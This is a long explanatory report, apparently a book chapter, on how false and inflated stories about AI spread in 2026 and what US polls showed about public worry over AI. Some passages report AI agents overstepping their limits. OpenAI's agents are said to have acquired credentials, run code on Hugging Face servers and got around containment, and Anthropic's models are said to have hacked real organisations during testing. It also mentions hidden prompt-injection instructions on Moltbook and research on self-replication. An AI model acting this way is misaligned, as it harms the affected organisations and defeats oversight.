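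In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction conveniently lets them avoid the harms that AI already causes. She adds that it came just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among individual readers, but executives choose what to discuss and reporters often follow them. In Congress, at least, the two concerns did not simply compete that September. Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" and had already proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres.

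## How false and inflated stories about AI spread in 2026

Nobody could quickly check Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone. Many other popular stories about AI in 2026 made factual claims about events, and several were false. Some began with something defensible, such as an accurate quotation or an honestly labeled video, and became misleading when people shared them without the context.

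### Moltbook and a robot dog

Moltbook opened on 28 January as a discussion site where AI agents could post and people could only read. Its agents soon appeared to found a religion based on crustaceans, declare humanity obsolete and plan a language that people couldn't understand. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Kahn compared the excitement with the Facebook chatbot scare of 2017 and quoted a normally sober science website's headline that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity.

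Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary users and within minutes found a way into its entire database, which anyone could read and alter. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering millions more with a short program. People could also post under an agent's name without using AI, and the site had no way to check whether a post came from an AI or a person.

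The ratio doesn't prove that people wrote the posts, since one person can own 88 agents that all write posts on their own. But it made the figure of 1.5 million of little use as a measure. And because people could pose as agents, a striking post wasn't reliable evidence of what agents do.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) mentions that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to their origins. Three of them showed agents discussing how to communicate in private. Two of these led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that had never existed. Stewart's correction is more credible because his institute warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a story about plotting machines would have helped its case.

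Li, of Tsinghua University, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. The software wakes agents at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly steadily, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post in bursts. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours would score about 0.2, and one with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 12 hours about 1.4. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of independent posting and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent looked independent, 36.8 per cent looked prompted and the rest fell in between.

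Li then found the agents that started six viral episodes. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three cases out of six are not enough to support that, and an agent on a laptop that its owner keeps closing would also post at irregular intervals. Li's claim that none of the six clearly came from an agent acting alone is better supported.

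Even a post that an agent wrote by itself would have been weak evidence of a plot. Kahn explains that the agents ran on language models that had been trained on large amounts of science fiction and Reddit threads and were no longer learning from experience. Such a model would predict that a bot on a forum for bots might ask for a private channel. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on Facebook's negotiating chatbots, suspected that the models' training data also included press coverage of his experiment.

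Some people profited from the excitement. The app sellers got free publicity, and a cryptocurrency that exploited the idea of conscious machines rose by 1,800 per cent, according to Li. The better-founded worry was about security. Many of the agents had access to their owners' files and passwords, and one analysis found that 2.6 per cent of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack agents. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled at the site, then called it a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their computers.

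Moltbook's figure of 1.5 million agents was promotional hype, and a smaller example followed in February. Galgotias University, near Delhi, displayed a robotic dog called Orion at an expo, and one of its professors said that the university's Centre of Excellence had developed it. Internet users soon challenged this, and the university had to give up its pavilion. *AI Video Shared As Chinese Robots Being Trained For War* (Das, 2026) reports that the university later admitted it had not developed the robot. Anyone who recognised the dog could expose that claim, but Moltbook's figure was not disproved until somebody looked inside the database.

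### Qualifications that went missing

In June many people came to believe that an AI had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The story began on 11 June, when Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing that companies should have to test advanced models before releasing them. He said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. According to Warner, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

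Rudd was describing an authorised test, in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The Economist quoted Warner accurately. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach" over the weekend of 20 and 21 June. That wording presented a test as an attack and a senator's memory of a private conversation as an official confirmation. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out that the NSA had issued no statement.

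Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, posted a clarification on 21 June. He thought even Warner's words should not be taken literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very specific conditions, and he said he should have added caveats. Two days later, Natural News' *NSA and Cyber Command Systems Breached by “Mythos” in Hours, Senator Says* (2026) reported that "an entity known as 'Mythos'" had breached the systems on 11 June, which was actually the date Warner spoke.

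Even the accurate version was alarming, because if Warner remembered correctly, a model had helped testers get through some of the world's best-defended networks within hours. But the NSA has not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

Headlines in October about Anthropic's experiments with household devices show a milder loss. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported that small AI models might be months away from being able to copy themselves between cheap internet-connected devices without human help. They cautioned that the tests were simplified, and that small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when carrying out the whole sequence. Any spread might also be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double. The forecast assumed that small models would keep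 improving at their past rate.

The headline of Lacsina's Gulf News article, *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, left out both the small models and the simplified tests, though the line beneath it included the small models and the phrase "months away". Tom's Guide ran a similar headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. Neither headline is false, because "could soon" still marks a forecast.

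The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, kept most of the conditions but overstated one finding. Zhou and Freeman found that small models could complete "many of the individual steps". Reuters wrote that they could complete "the many steps needed", which implies all of them, although it added in the next sentence that the models struggled with the full sequence.

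Anthropic had contributed to the problem. The title of its study says that AI models "may be capable" of copying themselves, which a reader could take to mean that they may already be able to. That was partly defensible, since stronger models had completed the whole sequence in the simplified tests. But the study's main claim was about small models and the near future.

Outside experts took the forecast seriously but thought the presentation was overdone. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* quotes Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, saying he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models to appear, but said Anthropic's test network had been easy to get through. He called "self-replicating" "somewhat of a misnomer" because the experiments did not show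 full copies spreading as a computer worm does.

Researchers as well as journalists can leave out qualifications. LaCroix and colleagues describe the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. Its text leaves open whether a neural network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method elicits reasoning. Most people read only the title, so they see only the claim that the model reasons. The words "rogue", "escape" and "got loose" have a similar effect in news about AI agents. They describe what happened reasonably well, but they also suggest a creature that wanted to be free.

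### Fiction that lost its label

A widely shared article described an event on 9 June 2027 involving about 47 billion AIs, in which three billion telephones ring at once, a message says "goodbye", and an order goes out to shut down the internet worldwide. The article cited Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as its source, but the Thai news site MGR Online checked his research and found none of these claims in it.

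Hendrycks did write *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argues that competition between companies and between states could favour AI systems that deceive people or seek power, because safer systems would be at a disadvantage. The paper discusses pressures and tendencies, and the scenario of ringing telephones does not appear in it. MGR Online judged that the writer had invented the scenario to help lay readers picture the danger. But a famous researcher's name and a precise date make a story look like a research finding, and some readers will believe it is one when it is shared without an explanation.

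On 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation, a TikTok account called "mAIson | AI Film Studio" posted a clip of a humanoid robot running through traffic and labelled it as AI-made. People in India then shared the clip without the label, as footage of a robot that had run away from an American laboratory without any command. The Hindi news channel Aaj Tak noticed that an ambulance in the clip had "Runlance" written on it, searched for matching images and found the labelled original. TikTok attaches the label to the post, so a copy saved and uploaded elsewhere may not carry it.

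Similar videos were appearing on every large platform. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), dated 22 September, describes videos of robots in blue hospital gowns running and jumping through busy city streets with the police behind them, often with captions in the style of television news. An X account posted one on 13 September with the claim, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." If the person who wrote that knew the video was AI-generated, it was disinformation. Other posts were closer to jokes, such as one in which the robot knocks over a popcorn cart, scores a goal in a football match and ends up in a flower seller's bicycle cart. Some posts carried the hashtag #AIVideo as well as #ViralNews, so viewers who read all the tags could probably tell that the videos were AI-generated.

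A video can mislead people about AI without being AI-generated. In July, a video from Indonesia drew millions of views. It shows a humanoid robot that appears to lose control and aim martial arts kicks at the staff around it. The robot was real, but its operators had programmed every move for a demonstration and filmed it as entertainment. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ «χάνει τον έλεγχο» και «επιτίθεται» σε εργαζομένους* compares this with a real accident from the month before, when a robot in a blue clown wig was performing a programmed spinning kick in public and hit a small child who had walked too close. Someone who watches a few seconds of either clip on a phone has little evidence for judging what happened.

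Large platforms pay some of their creators by how many people watch, so a video of a runaway robot can earn its maker money whether or not viewers believe it. The YouTube channel Species had the same incentive when it put "murder" in a title. A creator who adds "this is fiction" on screen loses some viewers.

### Yang's story, and what its critics denied

Andrew Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate, told the business channel CNBC on 16 September that he had met the head of an AI laboratory the day before. Comic Sands' *Andrew Yang Alleges Alarming Reason AI CEOs Actually Agreed To Slowdown* quotes him. Yang first said that the unnamed executive "has this belief" that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had planted self-replicating code all over the internet, which companies could therefore no longer use for testing. A few sentences later he presented the belief as fact,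 saying "So what happened is" and ending with the claim that the major companies had "polluted the internet". He also gave this as the reason the companies wanted a slowdown.

By the next day, an account on X was sharing the interview with the word "SHOCKING". International Business Times' *Andrew Yang Claims Rogue AI Agents Spread Self-Replicating Code Across the Internet* (2026) attributed the claim to Yang, but its full headline continued "As Revealed Incidents Multiply", which made the claim look like another confirmed event.

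Part of the story was true. The agents had left messages and commands for one another on public websites where anyone can store text or files. The technology site Gadget Review pointed out that this is very different from leaving code around the internet that would make other agents multiply, which nothing in the public record shows they did. Its fact-checkers didn't prove that no such code exists, which would be very hard to do. But Yang had no grounds for presenting the claim as fact, because his only source was anonymous and was only reporting a belief. Gadget Review added that companies encourage such stories when they publish accurate but incomplete reports, because second-hand accounts fill the gaps.

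The conservative website Townhall called the story "wildly untrue" but wrongly argued that models lack the freedom to gain credentials or run themselves on outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done much of this in July, when they acquired credentials from Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. The article also cited an X user's post telling any passing AI to copy itself. Nothing happened, but this showed only that one post had no visible effect on one website.

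Another Townhall article, on the household devices in October, comes close to denial, though much of it is fair. Its writer objects that people were treating two separate experiments by Anthropic's team as one. The first, he or she explains, was on whether cheap devices could run a model, and the second was on whether an agent could spread through a simulated network with its security deliberately switched off. Bailey made a similar point about the network. But the article ends by assuring readers that AI "does not randomly go rogue", remains "firmly within human control" and has shown little sign of being anything else.

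By then two leading companies had published evidence that conflicts with this. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, there were three intrusions by Anthropic's models, which the company found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Townhall's word "randomly" is partly justified in Anthropic's case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. It also reports that Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to public models. The models treated real organisations as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, however, had got around restrictions meant to contain them.

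Three months after both disclosures, Townhall's writer told readers that there had been little sign of trouble. This is a form of denial because it treats the incidents as trivial, even though the writer did not say that anyone had invented them.

False alarms make this attitude easier to hold. Someone who has seen the robots, the NSA breach and Yang's story discredited one after another has some reason to expect the same of the next report. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call a related effect the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that recordings can be faked, people caught on a genuine one can escape blame more easily. Conversely, the real break-ins made runaway robots easier to believe in. Aaj Tak ended its fact-check by describing those break-ins, so that readers would not conclude from one fake video that the danger was imaginary.

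### Whether false stories spread further than true ones

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of MIT published the best-known measurement of how true and false news spreads, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). They tracked about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all of stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts sped up the spread of both about equally, so the difference came from people's choices. The false stories were more novel, and the replies to them expressed more surprise, fear and disgust.

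Fact-checkers choose which stories to examine, and they may pick false ones that are already popular. Vosoughi and colleagues repeated the analysis on stories that fact-checkers had not chosen, using students to judge them, and got similar results. The finding is less certain to apply in 2026, because Twitter users at the time of the study mostly saw what the accounts they followed had shared. TikTok's software shows people videos by strangers, so a clip can reach millions with hardly anyone sharing it.

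The 2018 paper also gave the impression that false stories spread differently from true ones, through longer chains of people. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). When they compared false stories with true stories shared by the same number of people, nearly all the differences in shape and speed disappeared. False stories had longer chains because more people shared them. The simplest explanation is that false stories spread in the same way as true ones, but people are somewhat more likely to pass them on.

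Making people slightly less willing to share a false story could halve its reach, at least in a simple model. Suppose each person who shares the story leads 0.9 others, on average, to share it too. One share then leads to a total of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the average falls to 0.8, the total is five.

The number of false stories about AI can also rise simply because growing interest leads newspapers and websites to publish more. If 5 per cent of stories are false, an increase from 100 stories a year to 10,000 raises the number of false ones from 5 to 500. Readers who keep seeing false stories may conclude that reporting has got worse, even though it is as reliable as before. Even if reporting improved and the rate fell to 2 per cent, there would still be 200 false stories, forty times as many as at the start.

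Now suppose that people share each false story 1.7 times as often as a true one, as the figure from Twitter suggests, and that what people see depends on what others share. Out of every 100 stories, the 5 false ones count as 8.5 and the 95 true ones count as 95. False stories then make up 8.5 out of 103.5, or about 8 per cent, of what people see. That is noticeably more than 5 per cent, but the great majority of stories people see would still be true.

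All the numbers in this example are invented except the 1.7, which comes from a different decade and covers news on every subject. Nobody seems to have published figures on what fraction of AI stories are false, or on whether people share the false ones more. The teams that analysed AI coverage before and after ChatGPT's release did not check whether the claims in it were true. Fact-checkers' archives can't supply the rate either, because nobody submits accurate, routine reports for checking. To measure it, researchers would have to draw AI stories at random, verify each one and weight it by the size of its audience. The 2026 cases show how errors arise but are very weak evidence of how common they are.

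### Corrections, warnings and advice

Fact-checks change the minds of people who read them, but getting people to read them is difficult. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Corrections reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. But Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections "often do not go viral" and may miss the people who believed the original claim. She was speaking from experience and gave no count, but the NSA story fits her description, since Natural News still repeated it two days after Joshi's clarification.

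The quality of a correction matters too. Gadget Review separated what the agents had done from what Yang said they had done. Townhall denied both, so a reader who trusted it would have replaced one false belief with another. The NSA story would have been much harder to misread if the Economist had put "in an authorised test" beside the quotation. Adding those words would have taken less work than any correction, and everyone who saw the original sentence would have seen them, although someone shortening the quotation could still have cut them.

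"Prebunks" are warnings meant to reach people before a falsehood does. Lead Stories described the hospital robot videos as a genre, listed the phrases that recur in their captions and explained how to spot a fake. In one video the road markings spelled "ARECN" with the R upside down, and in another a corner shop was called "Policeice". Such guidance helps viewers judge videos that nobody has checked yet. But the article appeared nine days after the X post it examined, so it was an advance warning only for people who had not yet seen the videos. Misspelt signs are also a temporary clue, because image generators keep getting better at lettering.

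A warning about one kind of video may not carry over to the next. By 23 November Lead Stories had published another *Prebunk*, this time about AI-made robots fighting in an arena. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tried a broader approach in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), using short videos that taught people to recognise general tricks such as emotional language and false choices. After seeing some of the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers were about 5 per cent better at identifying the tricks. The gain is small, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people. The test measured only whether viewers could recognise a trick within a day of seeing the advertisement, not whether they shared fewer falsehoods.

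Fact-checks and warnings can also teach people to doubt what is true. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested several common remedies for misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) reports that the remedies lowered belief in true statements as well as false ones. This is a serious problem for AI stories, since the summer's real incidents sounded invented. A notice that only told people to be suspicious of videos of robots out of control would have led some people to dismiss the child's accident. Aaj Tak's method of pairing the fake with the documented cases seems better, although nobody has tested whether it avoids this problem.

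Researchers can prevent some errors before a journalist writes anything. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) advises researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, to explain what they mean by words such as "predict" or "reason", and to use a plainer word where one exists. When an interviewer says that a chatbot "thinks", Wilson suggests acknowledging that the shorthand is natural and then explaining what the system can't do, which is more likely to keep the listener's goodwill than a flat correction. Wilson also advises researchers to describe the test behind a claim and talk openly about failures, including what someone should have done differently.

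Wilson uses the history of AI to argue for modest promises. Research funding collapsed after earlier waves of enthusiasm, and according to a 1973 British government report, no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised. Researchers can show that the field is useful without promising a revolution by pointing to spam filters or searchable old books, both of which took years to mature. Wilson concedes that one person's restraint is unlikely to change how the public sees the whole field. This is the weak point of the advice, because researchers who exaggerate get immediate attention, while everyone shares the disappointment that follows.

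Wilson doesn't test these recommendations. Evidence from medicine suggests that the source's wording matters a good deal. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the studies behind them and the resulting news. When a press release overstated what a study had shown about cause and effect, 81 per cent of the news stories did the same, compared with 18 per cent when the press release was accurate. Sumner's team did not assign press releases at random, so more exciting studies may account for part of the gap. They also found little sign that exaggeration won a study more coverage. If the same holds for AI, Anthropic could have put "in simplified tests" in the title of its October report without losing many readers.

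## What people told pollsters and each other by autumn 2026

Pollsters conducted at least five national U.S. polls on AI in the month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Most respondents were worried about AI and wanted companies to develop it more slowly. The size of the majority depended heavily on the question, and older polls show that much of the worry predated Coxon's posts. As recently as June, very few voters counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them.

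### Slower, paused or stopped

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while Coxon's warning was still leading the news. Nearly half wanted a pause in AI development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a survey of 1,277 adults by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, conducted over four days ending on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut released its own poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September.

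All four asked about the speed of AI development, but they offered different answers.

| Poll | Choices | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or silent |
| AP-NORC | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
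| Quinnipiac | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

In Politico's poll, 48 per cent supported a pause when the only alternative was to carry on. In Quinnipiac's, 30 per cent supported a temporary stop when they could choose to slow down instead. The two proposals were similar, so many of those who chose Politico's pause would probably have settled for something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concludes from the network's own poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

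Most people still favoured caution when pollsters mentioned a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But "slower development" is vague, and people might answer differently if told which medicine or pay rise would be delayed.

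### What the 63 per cent said

The most quoted number of the autumn came from another question in the Politico poll. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's report that 63 per cent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines the 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one.

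The largest of these groups chose the mildest answer, "moderate". They may have been thinking of one chance in three or one in fifty, because the word has no set number, and people without a firm view often choose something near the middle of a scale. Politico's summary is loose but defensible. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went well beyond it. The respondents had judged the size of a risk, and a person can call a risk moderate without feeling any terror. An editor with the same table could have reported, just as truthfully and much less dramatically, that 37 per cent saw at least a significant risk.

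Quinnipiac got an even higher figure, 73 per cent, by asking whether people were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. As in the 2023 polls, asking what AI "could" do probably raised the figure. In late May and early June, The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, and only 27 per cent said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That poll preceded the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which may explain some of the difference. But 17, 27, 37, 63 and 73 per cent could all describe the same public, since each question was easier to agree with than the one before.

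### Agreement, sponsors and panels

The University of Wisconsin's October 2025 survey gives an idea of how much people's tendency to agree with statements can distort a poll. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 2,519 adults whether they agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and also whether they agreed that it would make life worse.

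If everyone had answered consistently, the share who agreed with one statement would roughly match the share who disagreed with the other. But 45 per cent agreed that AI would make life better, while only 35 per cent disagreed that it would make life worse. Similarly, 35 per cent agreed that it would make life worse, while only 26 per cent disagreed that it would make life better. Some respondents may have thought AI would do both, in different parts of life. Still, a campaigner who publishes only one of the two results can make support for either side look about ten points higher.

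California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* is an example of a news outlet putting such statements to volunteers. Eighty-eight per cent of those who replied agreed that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and 96 per cent agreed that its answers could influence important decisions without users noticing. The respondents were readers who felt strongly enough to reply, so the figures don't represent Californians as a whole.

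Sponsors also have influence, mainly because they choose the questions and decide which results to publicise. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, paid for *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. On the industry's side, Google paid for Ipsos (2026), a survey of about 21,000 people in 21 countries.

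YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 per cent, and a rogue AI that destroys civilisation was the least common, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, and it counts in the survey's favour that Anthropic published this unflattering figure. The large sample makes chance errors tiny, but it doesn't correct for leading questions or an unrepresentative panel.

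Most polls now take place online, and the important difference is how people join the panel. AP-NORC (2026) uses a panel that NORC recruits from randomly drawn households, and weights the answers to match census figures and the 2024 presidential vote. Pew Research Center and Ipsos also have randomly recruited panels, although Ipsos doesn't use its panel for every survey. Quinnipiac has live interviewers call random telephone numbers. On cheaper opt-in panels, people sign themselves up, often for small rewards, and some click through without reading. Pew once asked members of an opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 per cent of those under 30 said yes.

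Careless answers distort estimates of unusual opinions the most. If Politico's respondents came from an opt-in panel, some of the 17 per cent who called the destruction of humanity almost certain may simply have clicked the first answer. The AI Policy Institute tried to limit this problem by including attention checks and adjusting its results for who passed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) states that "all respondents were randomly selected", though they were reached by text message and through a panel. If the panel was made up of volunteers, choosing from it at random would still produce a sample of volunteers.

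### Had people become more worried?

Overall, public opinion changed surprisingly little. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That is almost the same as Politico's 63 per cent more than three years later, though the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March, despite the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's posts in between.

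In September, 39 per cent of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, a new high and up from 36 per cent a month earlier. A rise that large could be due to chance, which can produce a difference of nearly four points between polls of about 1,300 people each.

Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported early in 2026 that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 71 per cent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's September poll. The three pollsters asked different questions, which is a much likelier explanation for the drop after May than Americans growing calmer over a summer in which AI agents attacked a company. Fox News tells readers of its polls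 that question wording and order can influence results.

Most of the apparent rise between 2023 and 2026 in the share of people who think AI development is too fast disappears when unsure respondents are left out. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey put that share at 49 per cent, but 19 per cent of its respondents chose "not sure", whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Leaving out the unsure raises the 2023 figure to about 60 per cent.

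Fear of losing control also seems to have been fairly steady. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October 2026, 62 per cent expressed it. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 67 per cent said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). A slightly different question or sample could explain the five-point difference.

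Reports credit the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who tested campaign messages in 2025, with finding that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent. A fall that large would be remarkable, especially as other pollsters recorded almost no movement over the same period. *On the Razor's Edge*, the foundation's account of its 2025 survey, described AI as a public concern "about to break into the mainstream".

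The 67 per cent matches the Ipsos figure for August 2025, which may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the reported fall compares answers to two pollsters' questions, and a difference in format can easily produce a gap of 31 points. For example, Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. Days after that poll's release, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to tick all the feelings about AI that applied to them from a list, and 47 per cent ticked "concerned". The difference in format is a much more likely explanation for this 33-point gap than a sudden change in opinion. Seismic doesn't appear to have published the wording and samples of both its surveys side by side, so the reported fall is not usable evidence of a trend.

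In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed research on public attitudes for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and found a lack of good studies that track opinion over time. That has begun to change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats its main questions to a randomly recruited panel, and by July it had completed two rounds with about 1,300 people each.

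### Parties and generations

Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved apart in their views of AI risk while the average stayed level. They barely differed in October 2025, when Eom and colleagues found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI very risky for society. *What concerns people about AI?* (Travis M.), a smaller American study from the same month, also found no link between people's overall concern and their politics.

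By June 2026, 61 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans worried that AI would take a job in their household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. When Politico asked about a pause, 58 per cent of those on the left and 44 per cent of those on the right supported one.

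These questions differ from the ones in 2025, so the gap may partly reflect their subjects. President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and a Republican who considers AI dangerous may still side with him on what to do about it. The parties differed less about the danger itself. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right saw at least a moderate risk. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue.

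Age differences are harder to interpret. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60, and Eom and colleagues had found the youngest adults most likely to call AI very risky. Fox News found the reverse, with voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. But Fox News asked about the *use* of AI and interviewed only registered voters. In some states most of the very young are not registered, and those who are may differ from those who aren't. Gallup (2026) concluded from its yearly survey with Bentley University that young adults were becoming more sceptical, so the gap between them and older adults may also be growing.

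### Worried, but about other things first

Jain's figures from early summer show unusually clearly that voters can worry about AI without treating it as a priority. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 per cent thought extinction was likely and also named AI.

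Roughly one in fourteen voters who expected AI to cause human extinction put it among their top two issues, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone hardly seems to have affected how important people said the issue was.

One explanation is that many of the 27 per cent did not firmly believe it, since people can say "likely" to a pollster without much conviction. Others may be resigned. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an interview about the AP-NORC poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control" AI. A person who feels like that has little reason to name it as a problem for politicians to fix.

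People's concern about AI also depends on whether they are thinking of society or themselves. Travis M. asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. Forty-three per cent were more concerned for society, and 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves. When the same people rated 16 possible problems, they gave the highest ratings to misinformation, scams and use by authoritarian governments. In a YouGov poll of December 2025 that listed possible causes of catastrophe, 16 per cent picked robots or AI, compared with 34 per cent for climate change, 26 per cent for a pandemic and 22 per cent for an asteroid.

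About half of the 4,531 adults in the June Reuters/Ipsos poll feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. The finding is fairly solid because Ipsos (2026) drew the sample from its randomly recruited panel. But a household may include several workers, so a question about the respondent's own job would probably get a lower figure.

Events in September drew more public attention to AI risk, though they did not necessarily make people consider it more important. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

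### Outside the United States

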